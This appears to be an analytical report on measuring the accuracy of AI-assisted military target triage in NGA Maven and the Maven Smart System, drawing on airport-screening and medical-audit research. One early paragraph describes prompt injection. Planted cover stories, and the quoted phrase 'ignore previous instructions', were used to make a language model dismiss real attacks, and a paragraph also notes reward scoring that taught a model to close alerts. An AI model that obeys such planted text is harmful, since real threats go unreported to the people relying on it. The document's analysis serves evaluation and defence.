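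That result is impressive, but the test was narrow. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so forwarding every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The team also designed the system after studying mistakes on the same alerts. New kinds of attack would be a better test, and Canale's system found only 17 percent of those.

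Training a model for triage can make it worse if it rewards the wrong thing. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alarm and half a point for passing an attack to a person, and took away 1 point for closing an attack. Under this scheme, closing an alert earns more points on average than passing it on whenever the chance of an attack is below 40 percent. This treats a missed attack as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm passed to a person, whereas the earlier launcher example used 199 times. After training, the model closed 43 to 86 percent of alerts about unfamiliar attacks across six runs, compared with 36 percent before. Canale suspects the scoring caused this but could not prove it.

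An enemy can also plant text that leads the model to dismiss real threats. In Canale's tests, simple orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did. An automated attacker inserted these into the text that the model would read, claiming for instance that a maintenance team had authorised a suspicious program. Within eight attempts, it got the weaker model to dismiss 56 percent of the attacks it had previously kept. A military version might be a fake radio message describing a launcher as farm machinery. The object detector would not read the message, but a language model that combines intercepts with detections would.

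### Patterns across thousands of detections

The known military uses of language models, such as the search for patterns over time that Sean Batir described, are closer to summarising information than to dismissing alerts. According to CSIS, a Palantir blog post from March 2026 shows object detections from another company's AI entering MSS, where users can ask an AI agent about them in ordinary language. In a second example, an agent receives detections from drones and recommends next steps. None of these accounts includes an error rate.

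Summarizing detections can hide a real object as effectively as dismissing them. If an agent reduces 3,000 detections to a paragraph about ordinary traffic and one of them is a launcher, anyone who reads only the paragraph will miss it. Linking each sentence to the detections it summarizes would let readers check the sentence, but wouldn't help them find detections that the summary omits.

The model may also find meaningless patterns. If it compares 2,000 pairs of sites for traffic that rises and falls together, and each pair has a 1 percent chance of matching by coincidence, it will report about 20 false connections. Repeated errors by the object detector are even more misleading. For example, if the detector mistook a shadow for a truck every sunny afternoon at three, the data would show a vehicle with a regular schedule.

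Results for one language model may not hold for its replacement. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude powered these functions in MSS until the Pentagon, in a dispute over permitted uses, required its vendors to remove it from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Any headquarters that had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

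### From known objects to anomalies

NGA also wants Maven to flag anomalies, or departures from what is normal at a place. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* reported that Whitworth said in 2025 this was the programme's next chapter. His examples were an adversary's truck where nobody expected one, and a weapons facility that suddenly becomes very busy or very quiet. This could reduce the load, because an analyst would not have to look at 40 trucks in a depot that always holds about 40. It could also catch things that a filter for known objects would exclude.

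The software first needs a baseline for each site, such as the usual number of vehicles and how much it varies. It then flags counts far from that baseline. Suppose it watches 10,000 sites and flags any daily count more than three standard deviations from the site's average. If the counts follow a bell curve, it will flag about 27 sites a day by chance alone. Real counts fit the curve less well, because harvests, holidays and training exercises all change traffic for harmless reasons.

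Canale's results show how much the baseline matters. Software that looked for unusually large data transfers without considering the time of day raised alerts about routine nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 real thefts of one kind. Software that used baselines for each user, table and hour, and similar baselines for copying between systems, caught 29 of 39 large thefts with no additional false alarms. But flagging anything new in the real login records produced 32,000 signals a day.

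Novelty is also less informative when many things are changing. In one of the simulations, a system that gave less weight to common signals caught 70 percent of attacks by new malicious programs. When the company began installing 300 harmless new programs a day, the system caught 5 percent. The first weeks of a war would change traffic at thousands of sites at once, so anomaly flagging may work best in the months before, when a command still has a stable baseline to compare against. Even then, an enemy could add one launcher a week to a depot until the software treated them as normal.

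## How can the quality of triage be measured?

A command that raises its alert threshold or adds a second reader needs to know whether its triage has improved. Software can log how fast reviewers click and how often they reject an alert. But to find out whether they were right, somebody has to establish what was on the ground, including in the places where they decided there was nothing.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
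|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision of model and reviewer together | How many real objects get through, and how many accepted alerts are real | Whether the model or the reviewer made the mistake |
| Waiting time by priority | Whether urgent alerts reach a person in time | Whether that person decided well |
| Review time | Whether there was time for a proper check | Whether the reviewer made one |
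| Override rate (the share of alerts that reviewers reject) | How often people depart from the model | Who was right |
| Agreement between reviewers | Whether people answer consistently | Whether their shared answer is correct |
| Results by hour of shift and by load | When performance falls | Why it falls, unless the alerts were equally hard |

### What the software can log

Average waiting times can hide long waits for urgent alerts. If 900 routine alerts wait one minute each and 100 urgent ones wait an hour, the average is 6.9 minutes. Reporting each priority separately solves this, but an alert that nobody opens has no waiting time to report. A team that reviews the newest alerts first and lets old ones expire could therefore report short waits, unless it also has to report how many expired. Waiting time should be measured from when the sensor takes the picture, because a truck can drive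 away before a computer processes the image.

Review times are harder to interpret. An alert may stay open for five minutes because the reviewer is on the phone, and an expert may recognise a familiar ship in two seconds. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* that people usually take less time to report a target than to decide that there isn't one. A reviewer who dismisses most alerts will therefore tend to look slower than one who accepts most, so it is fairer to compare reviewers' times for acceptances and dismissals separately.

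The override rate is the easiest measure to misread. In this invented example, two reviewers each receive 100 alerts and reject 10.

| | Attentive reviewer, good model | Inattentive reviewer, poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts received | 88 | 30 |
| Real alerts accepted | 87 | 27 |
| False alerts accepted | 3 | 63 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of accepted alerts that are real | 97% | 30% |

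An inspector who saw only the override rate could not tell these two reviewers apart. The inspector can learn more from changes in the rate. If snow halves the model's precision and the reviewer still accepts 90 percent of alerts, the reviewer probably isn't looking closely. An attentive reviewer would start rejecting more, even without knowing why the alerts had got worse.

Agreement between reviewers has a similar problem when real objects are rare. Suppose two people review the same 1,000 alerts and each accepts 20, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 970 alerts, or 97 percent, because both dismissed nearly everything. Two people who each accepted 20 alerts at random would agree on about 96 percent. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement:

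kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example kappa is about 0.23, which is poor. Agreement can also vary widely within one task. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 airport screeners to rate features of X-ray images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the screeners' agreement was 0.94 for how cluttered a bag was but only 0.04 for a rare kind of distortion, which hardly any two of them saw in the same image.

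Even when reviewers judge independently, perfect agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since one good decoy can fool both of them.

### The errors that leave no trace

Accepted alerts go on to further checks, but dismissed ones normally don't. The military can therefore learn that a reviewer mistook a fuel truck for a launcher, but it rarely learns that a reviewer dismissed a real launcher.

Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias". It arises because doctors mostly do the definitive test on patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of the patients, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease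 in five.

Among patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91 percent. But the five missed cases came from biopsies of only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans, which implies about 50 cases in that whole group. The same adjustment gives about 67 cases among patients with abnormal scans. The scan's recall is then 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

### Auditing the dismissed alerts

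The remedy is to check a random sample of dismissals. Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 alerts, and its reviewers accept 1,000 and dismiss 9,000. Follow-up shows that 800 of the accepted alerts were real. Senior analysts then review a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts, with better evidence and more time, and find that six were real.

estimated wrongful dismissals = 9,000 × (6 ÷ 300) = 180

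estimated reviewer recall = 800 ÷ (800 + 180) = 82 percent

Without the audit, the records would show 800 known real objects, all of them accepted, and a recall of 100 percent.

The recall estimate of 82 percent is uncertain because it depends on only six wrongful dismissals found in a sample of 300. The usual 95 percent interval for six in 300 runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, which implies between 66 and 387 wrongful dismissals in total and a recall between 67 and 92 percent. If a headquarters found six one month and three the next, the drop would be weak evidence that triage had improved, since chance could easily explain it.

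Checking more dismissals makes the estimate more precise, though slowly. If the analysts checked 1,200 and found 24 wrongly dismissed alerts, the estimate would still be 82 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 75 to 87 percent. At ten minutes per check, the work would grow from 50 hours to 200.

The analysts could get a more precise estimate from the same 300 checks by using the model's scores. Suppose that 150 of the 180 missed objects are among the 1,000 dismissed alerts with the highest scores. Splitting the checks evenly between those 1,000 alerts and the other 8,000 would cut the margin of error by about a third. The analysts would then have to count each missed object they found in the high-scoring group as about seven, and each one in the low-scoring group as about 53. Checking only the high-scoring group would recover more launchers per hour, but the analysts could not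 use the results to estimate the reviewers' recall.

Lawyers use a similar check when software helps them sort large collections of documents before a trial. They draw a random sample from the discarded documents and calculate the share that was relevant, called the elusion rate. Hunton, a US law firm, describes a case in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportional. In an example from ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded ones. That sample is more than three times as large as the one in the military example, but recall could still be anywhere from 83 to 99 percent.

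A low elusion rate can be misleading when real objects are rare. In the earlier launcher example, 90 of 10,089 alerts were real. A reviewer who dismissed all the alerts would have an elusion rate of 0.9 percent and a recall of zero. An audit of 300 of those dismissals would have about a 7 percent chance of finding none of the 90 launchers.

Several other things can spoil an audit:

- **The sample may not be random.** Cronin and Vickers explain that the standard correction assumes that only the test result affected who got checked. If officers pick dismissals that already worried them, they will probably find too many misses, and if reviewers choose which of their own decisions to submit, they may find too few.
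- **Nobody may have checked the accepted alerts.** If the headquarters assumed that all 1,000 were real, it would calculate a recall of 85 percent instead of 82. A second article from ACEDS recommends sampling accepted documents as well as discarded ones for this reason.
- **The auditors may make mistakes.** If they wrongly identified an object in just 1 percent of the empty images, they would report about nine finds instead of six, and estimated recall would fall to 75 percent.
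- **Some cases may stay unresolved.** If the analysts could not decide about 12 more of the 300, the central estimate could be anywhere from 60 to 82 percent, before allowing for chance.

Checking accepted and dismissed alerts against evidence of different quality also distorts the result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results with a superior method and negative results with a different one makes a test look better in both respects. The military equivalent would be to send a drone to check accepted alerts but review dismissed ones using the same blurred picture.

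Routine audits of negative results exist in medicine. US rules require laboratories that examine cervical smears to review at least 10 percent of the cases that their screeners judged negative. The sample must include some higher-risk patients as well as random cases, and the screener should not know in advance which slides a supervisor will re-examine. In the military example, 10 percent would mean 900 audits.

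### When an audit finds nothing

If the 300 audited dismissals contained no real objects, the formula would give a recall of 100 percent, but the analysts would have ruled out only a high rate of misses.

If a check of n independent cases finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. If an error occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for groups of more than 30 patients.

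If an audit of 300 dismissals finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 percent. Up to 90 of the 9,000 dismissals could still be real objects, so recall could be as low as 90 percent. To support a claim that recall was above 95 percent, the analysts would need to audit about 640 dismissals and find no misses. For 99 percent, they would need to audit about 2,500, more than a quarter of all dismissals, and again find none.

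This problem has occurred in published research. Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100 percent. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and none of those who had tested negative had the disease. A single case of disease among them would have reduced the estimate to 70 percent. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10 percent had their results checked. Its estimate of how well the test separated sick from healthy people was no more precise than that of a fully checked study of 100 people.

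### Objects the model never marked

An audit of dismissed alerts can't find objects the model never marked, such as a launcher it missed. If the model marks 80 percent of real objects and reviewers accept 82 percent of those, the two together find about 66 percent. A headquarters that reported only its reviewers' recall of 82 percent would leave out the model's misses.

Estimating how many objects the model missed requires a separate search of the raw data, including images where the model marked nothing. Random sampling works for common objects such as cars, but it is nearly useless for launchers because they are so rare. The model in the launcher example missed 10 launchers among about 990,000 unmarked tiles, so an analyst who searched 10,000 of those tiles at random would have about a 10% chance of finding even one.

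A more practical method is to start with objects that were located some other way. If radio intercepts and human sources independently locate 50 launchers, and the model marked 40 of them, its estimated recall is 80 percent, with an interval of roughly 66 to 90 percent. But launchers whose crews talk on the radio may also be poorly camouflaged, in which case the model would find a smaller share of the others. A command could also park its own vehicles at known places and photograph them. That gives reliable results for its own vehicles in that landscape, but an enemy's vehicles may look quite different.

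### Test items at airports

A command could plant alerts whose correct answers it already knows, rather than try to establish the answers afterwards. Airports have tested screeners this way for decades with threat image projection (TIP), in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

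The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

TIP makes threats less rare, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare objects, and it gives each screener a hit rate. But that hit rate describes people who expect test items and get regular feedback. If a command measured its reviewers this way for a month and then stopped, their performance might fall below the measured level.

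The best evidence on whether such scores are reliable comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million test items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 test items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

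A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

If 100 test alerts give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.9 takes about 386. A military reviewer who handled 400 alerts a shift, 2 percent of them planted as tests, would see 100 test alerts in 13 shifts and 386 in 49. By then the reviewer's skill, the model and the war might all have changed.

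Reliability at the airport also fell over the four years, apparently because scores rose. When nearly everyone finds more than 90 percent of the items, a test can hardly distinguish good screeners from very good ones. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 items per screener, and nobody saw that many. Scores may have risen because the screeners became better at their job or because they learned to recognise the test images, but the data could not show which.

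Buser and colleagues tested whether TIP scores reflect the ability to find real threats by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons or dummy bombs past the screeners. Screeners with a TIP score one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79 percent of the items, less than would be expected from their TIP scores. TIP is therefore useful for comparing people or periods, but a reviewer who finds 90 percent of planted launchers should not be expected to find 90 percent of real ones.

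### What a military version would need

TIP's biggest gap is that it normally scores only hits and misses, so a screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect hit rate. The covert-test study had no usable count of false alarms, because the system recorded only how many bags screeners rejected, and they were right to reject many of those for other reasons, such as too much liquid. A military test should therefore plant false alerts as well as real ones. A command could then calculate a reviewer's d′ and criterion, and tell whether hits fell because the reviewer got worse at distinguishing real alerts from false ones or because the reviewer wanted more evidence before escalating an alert.

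Planted false alerts would also show whether a high acceptance rate comes from an accurate model or careless review. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of all alerts is barely checking if they also accept 85 percent of the planted ones. If they accept only 10 percent of the planted ones, most of the model's alerts are probably correct.

Realism is harder to achieve. The 51 screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues also judged whether 600 test images looked real. After correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34 percent showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on a small purse. The rate was 65 percent for threats the software had placed among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those it had placed in a bag. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding bombs.

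A fake launcher planted in an image to test reviewers would have to match the image's sun angle, shadows, resolution and tracks in the mud. It would also have to fit the reviewer's other data. A reviewer who checks radar, radio intercepts and last week's picture will notice that the launcher appears only in the current image, so careful reviewers would be the most likely to see through a crude test.

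Replaying old alerts with known answers would avoid most of the image flaws. Some airport systems similarly show complete stored images of bags, which lets staff remove unrealistic ones beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. But an archive of confirmed launchers, like the mammogram tests based on known cancers, leaves out those that nobody found. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners need to detect. A military command would need to add new decoys and camouflage to its library as soon as the enemy used them.

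An organisation also has to collect the scores and choose its tests sensibly. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, get complete TIP results from its airports and analyse them nationally. The TSA has since carried out the part of the recommendation about missing results. In a later report on covert tests, GAO found that one of the two TSA offices running them chose scenarios largely by professional judgement rather than from the agency's own assessment of the most likely threats.

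### Measuring the effect of hours and load

Error rates on ordinary alerts are difficult to compare across a shift, because hard alerts may be more common at certain times. Night images may be worse, for example, and an enemy attack produces more alerts and more smoke. Test items that software plants at random times should be about equally hard at every hour.

Airport researchers have used TIP in this way. Latscha and colleagues analysed 642,035 decisions by 1,482 screeners, in sessions of up to 25 minutes. The hit rate fell over a session, and fell faster when screeners had more bags to inspect per minute, but the effects were small. For a screener with a hit rate of 90 percent, one standard deviation more time at the screen would lower it by about 0.2 percentage points. Working in a quiet room away from the passengers would raise it by about 0.9 points.

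Reviewers can miss more in longer sessions. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to an hour. Their hit rate stayed stable when the load was low or average, but under a high load they worked faster and missed more as time went on. The paper also cites an earlier study in which screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute found 94 percent of test items at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

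At the Army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour, one analyst working alone would face about three times the bag-screening load, while 20 people sharing the work would each handle less than one alert a minute. The comparison is rough because judging a satellite image differs from checking a bag, but it suggests that hourly results should always be reported with the load per person.

Measuring performance by hour takes a lot of data. If a reviewer's 100 test items are spread over an eight-hour shift, each hour has only 12 or 13, and one extra miss lowers that hour's score by about 8 percentage points. Commands would have to pool results across reviewers and account for who was on duty, because a night shift may score badly only because its reviewers are weaker. In the 2023 study, individual differences explained 9.9 percent of the variation in hits, while time, load and the other measured conditions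 together explained 1.8 percent.

### When a test item enters the real system

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray screen. According to AviationPros, a trade news site, she pressed the button that should have identified the image as a test, but the software did not respond, and she told her supervisor. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) reports that staff then searched the bags by hand. They could not find the device because it was only a test image, and they evacuated the airport. Checkpoints closed for two hours and at least 120 flights were affected.

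Everyone in Atlanta followed the procedure, and the head of the TSA said he was pleased with how the screeners had performed. The hand search should have been a safeguard, but when it found nothing, nobody concluded that the threat was imaginary. SecurityInfoWatch reports that officials also evacuated a terminal at Dulles airport, near Washington, after screeners could not tell whether they were looking at a test image or a bag with a gun in it.

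In a military system, a fake launcher planted as a test could lose its label and appear on a map that thousands of people share. Staff might send a drone to look for it and, when the drone found nothing, conclude that the launcher had moved and widen the search. In the worst case, somebody could attack a real vehicle near the invented coordinates.

A command could reduce this risk by removing every planted item as soon as the reviewer answers, before the alert can reach other programs. It could also check each nomination against a separate list of planted items, kept in software independent of the review platform. Reviewers who see many test items might still make the opposite mistake and take a strange but real launcher for another test. They might also relax after learning that an object they reported was not planted.

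Running the tests on a replayed copy of the queue would be much safer, but reviewers would know that nothing was at stake, so the results would be a poor measure of how they work during a crisis. Suspending live tests during combat has a similar drawback, because the command would have no measurements when the load was highest.

### The cost of knowing what was there

Every accurate measure of triage needs people to establish the right answers, and they are often the same experts who do the triage. Whitworth's warning about taking 15 percent of analysts' day concerned labels for training models, but it gives a sense of the time involved. That share of an eight-hour day is 72 minutes per analyst. For the team of 130 in the earlier example, it would total 156 hours a day, the work of almost 20 full-time analysts.

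NGA can't simply reuse its analysts' existing reports as labels. Whitworth told the conference covered by Breaking Defense that labelling differs from making "structured observations", the agency's usual way of recording what an image shows. An analyst might record that a depot looks busier than usual, whereas a labeller has to mark which pixels show a truck.

Measuring triage should take much less work than training a model, because a few hundred well-chosen cases can be enough. The audit of 300 dismissals would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. A weekly audit would use about 1 percent of the working time of a team of 130, or 6 percent for a cell of 20. Ten minutes is a guess, though, and some cases would need a new drone flight or a second satellite image.

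Junior staff or contractors could do some of the labelling, but an auditor who is less able than the original reviewer will wrongly label some correct dismissals as misses. To save senior analysts' time, two people could label each audited case independently and refer only their disagreements to a senior analyst, but this won't catch mistakes they both make.

### Why damage assessment is a poor substitute

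After a strike, analysts study images to judge whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. The military makes many of these assessments anyway, but their use as ground truth for triage is limited because they cover only alerts that passed every stage of review. If the headquarters with 10,000 alerts struck 50 of the 800 real objects and none of the false ones, damage assessments would cover 0.5 percent of the alerts and none of the 9,000 dismissals. They would show a precision of 100 percent, although one in five accepted alerts was false.

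Damage assessment is also meant to establish what a strike destroyed, not whether the target was correctly identified. An analyst can correctly report that a weapon destroyed the intended building even if that building was a school. A burnt decoy may look much like a burnt launcher, and the analyst usually starts with a target folder that records what the object was supposed to be. Large secondary explosions are good evidence that a building held ammunition, but their absence doesn't prove that it held none.

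A strike can reveal that a reviewer made a terrible mistake in accepting an alert, as it did in Minab. To learn how often reviewers make such mistakes, a command would have to check accepted alerts before any strike, while the objects are still intact and can be identified.

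## What has been measured and published about military systems?

Most published results on Maven measure speed or staffing. A targeting cell's errors are harder to measure than its speed, because counting them requires independent knowledge of what was on the ground. The military may have error figures that it has not released.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted result on MSS comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of the US time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell dealt with targets that might soon move and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The Corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one "benefitted from more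 than two thousand staff members".

The Corps developed its version of MSS in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the Corps's headquarters and now runs three times a year, according to the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Participants practise finding and identifying possible targets, removing those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They start with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

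Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They wanted to know how the Army and its contractors had managed to build the software, not how well it performed. The comparison with 2003 is only a few sentences long, with no source for either staffing figure and no definition of "match".

The missing definition matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2003 cell spent an hour on each target and worked on 50 at once. A modern cell that also spent an hour on each target but worked on one at a time would match its speed per target while handling a fiftieth as many. If both cells instead handled the same number of targets a day, each person in the modern cell would do the work of 100 people in 2003.

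The two staff counts may also cover different groups. The 2,000 people whom the cell "benefitted from" could include staff who supported it from elsewhere. The Corps also had outside help from company engineers, who worked beside the soldiers during exercises. If a fair count for the modern cell were 200, the saving would still be 90 percent, rather than 99 percent.

The two groups' tasks also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who could hide, move and shoot back. An exercise can imitate some of this, but its organisers decide how many targets appear and when it ends.

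Probasco does not report false alarms or misses for either cell. The Swedish breast screening trial reported both a 44 percent cut in reading work and the number of cancers each method missed. Without a similar count for Scarlet Dragon, it is unclear whether the 99 percent cut in staff came with fewer mistakes, the same number or many more.

The claim may be based on good data. The Corps shared data from MSS with the research team under an agreement with CSET and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Probasco did not publish those data and considered it inappropriate to publish details of the system while the military was using it.

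Later accounts made the result sound firmer. In May 2025, Whitworth said the Corps had used Maven to "match and even exceed" the earlier cell's performance, and that the cell of 2003 "had" more than 2,000 people. He may have known of newer exercises, but he gave no new measurements. CSIS quoted Probasco's original wording and called it the most striking public measure of the platform's productivity gains. Probasco, Whitworth and CSIS were all describing the same result.

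In August 2024, C4ISRNET reported that a "target pass" in the Scarlet Dragon exercises took less than a minute. The phrase seems to mean handing a target's details from one part of the force to another. That time doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the target beforehand, or whether it was the right one.

### What officials choose to count

How commanders measured the project probably affected what the developers improved. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who led the Corps when Scarlet Dragon began, judged the project by targeting efficiency, not by whether the team met development milestones. This freed the team to change direction when something didn't work. It also gave them a stronger reason to remove delays than to look for unnoticed errors.

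In his 2025 speech, NGA director Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but he judged the agency's year by the speed of inference. That measure doesn't account for accuracy, so a faster model would score better even if it mislabeled objects. Inference also ends before human review begins, so the measure would be the same whether reviewers checked every alert or none.

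Whitworth's measure doesn't show whether his agency is getting better at what he called most vital. Speed does have some bearing on accuracy, because a correct detection of a truck becomes wrong once the truck drives away. An agency short of computing power also has good reason to track its delays.

His successor, Bredenkamp, also emphasised speed, testifying in 2026 that computer vision allowed analysts to "rapidly triage" intelligence. The next table gives other results officials have made public. C4ISRNET reported the first, Whitworth gave the third to reporters in 2024, and the others come from his 2025 speech.

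| Task | Published result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a target in Scarlet Dragon | Under one minute | Time |
| Creating a request for new satellite images | From 60 minutes to 5 | Time |
| Producing one report on the war in Gaza | From about 600 staff hours to about 200 | Labour |
| Processing safety messages for ships | About 65 percent less time | Time |
| Entering data from safety messages for ships | 35 percent fewer errors | Errors |

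The Gaza report is the closest of these to image review. Whitworth told reporters that tracking something like damage from week to week takes many people (Defense Writers Group, 2024). He credited computer vision and better record-keeping with cutting the time from 600 hours to 200. He did not say whether analysts missed more or less damage in 200 hours than in 600.

Being able to write a satellite image request in five minutes could help reviewers who want a second source before accepting an alert, but the satellite still has to pass over the site.

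The last row shows that NGA can count errors and publish the result. Errors in these messages are easier to find than errors in image review, because a person can compare an entry with the original message at any time. When a reviewer dismisses a launcher in an image, nobody can check the decision in a similar way unless somebody takes another picture.

### What accreditation covers

NGA has a scheme, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, for approving computer-vision models. GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which analysts draw from images and maps. Whitworth announced a pilot of the scheme in August 2024 and said he wanted common standards for accuracy and for distinguishing combatants from civilians. He expected models that support formal intelligence judgements to be accredited, and warned that errors in positive identification could lead to an apology on behalf of the nation.

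In its press release, NGA (2024) said that accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". Taken literally, this is a check on how developers build and test a model. A team could do both well and still find that its model recognises only 60 percent of tanks. Such a model could pass if NGA does not also require a minimum score.

Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA had developed criteria for its "model card", a standard description of a model, but didn't list them. He also said accreditation would offer assurance that models work "with integrity and precision", which suggests test results matter as well as procedures.

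None of these descriptions includes the people who review a model's detections. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) covers them in a separate training course for developers and users, who sign a pledge at the end to develop or use AI responsibly. NGA says the course teaches them to assess risk. That could be valuable, but completing a course doesn't measure how well someone sorts alerts.

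An accredited model can therefore give very different results with different reviewers. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the neutral reviewer accepted 227, of which 37 percent were real. The lenient reviewer accepted 548, of which 18 percent were real. Both used the same model, so its accreditation would have been equally valid in both cases.

Accrediting models separately makes practical sense because NGA Maven sends detections to dozens of tools with thousands of users, and the agency can't test every combination. It could still test a model with a sample of analysts under light and heavy loads. The agency would learn much more about triage this way than by testing the model alone.

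By May 2025, nine months after the pilot began, NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and one developed by another intelligence organisation. Whitworth had earlier refused to say how many models his agency had, except that the number was significant. Most of Maven's models were therefore probably still unaccredited, although the accredited one could have produced a large share of the detections.

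NGA opened the process more widely in 2026. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a campaign inviting companies to have their models validated in a 90-day process. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives the campaign's closing date as 21 July. According to SpaceNews, accreditation could help a company win government contracts because buyers would regard its models as vetted for operational use.

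Ninety days is too short to collect new images from every season, so any test of a model in snow would have to use older images. The Corps and its contractors also developed, tested and released new versions of MSS in 90-day cycles. If a company retrains a model that often, a newer version may be ready by the time NGA approves the old one. Whitworth said he wanted accreditation to be "swift and repeatable", which would help if NGA rechecks models after they change.

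NGA says it has helped to improve computer vision models "to meet or exceed" human performance, but US Special Operations Command has been much less positive about the technology. In a notice on a site that lists Department of Defense contracts, the command told potential suppliers that "computer vision rarely performs as intended" and produces missed detections and wrong labels. The notice concerned models for unmanned vehicles, which often have to run on small computers, so it does not assess NGA Maven. The command also had a reason to stress the faults of existing products, because it wanted something better. Still, the two statements differ enough that neither is a good substitute for a test.

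### What official reviewers examined

Two reports by the Pentagon's inspector general concern Maven or the network its developers used. Probasco writes that both largely support the way the Maven team worked, but neither is about triage.

The first report, from January 2022, found that the team had successfully monitored and managed contracts. It mainly recommended that the team document its methods so that others could learn from them. The inspector general noted that AI needed close monitoring, using techniques that existing procurement procedures did not cover. The second report, from January 2023, examined the cyber security of a network on which the military and its contractors shared data and software.

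These findings are useful for assessing other risks, but neither report is evidence that people review Maven's detections well. A well-run contract can still deliver a model that fails in snow, and a secure network can still carry false alarms to a tired reviewer.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the wider plan that MSS serves, which aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the US services and their allies. According to CSIS, GAO reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the plan and had yet to set concrete goals or track progress towards them. GAO also found duplicated work, restrictive rules on data and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned".

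The last finding matters for triage. Suppose evaluators at a Scarlet Dragon exercise found that reviewers dismissed twice as many real alerts in the last hour of a shift. If the Corps did not share the result, other commands would not know about the problem and could keep scheduling the same long shifts.

In a GAO report on how agencies buy AI, officials described early testing and continuous evaluation as challenges. Some agencies bought AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies the model's output on an ongoing basis. Continuous evaluation matters more under these contracts because the vendor may change the model after the customer has tested it.

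### Does faster work keep its rigour?

CSIS claims that MSS can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because the platform lets users validate the AI's labels. But a reviewer can validate a label after two seconds or two minutes, so the option to check doesn't guarantee a good check.

A better argument for the claim is that a team can work much faster without spending less time on analysis if software mainly speeds up data gathering. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, as saying that before these technologies people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

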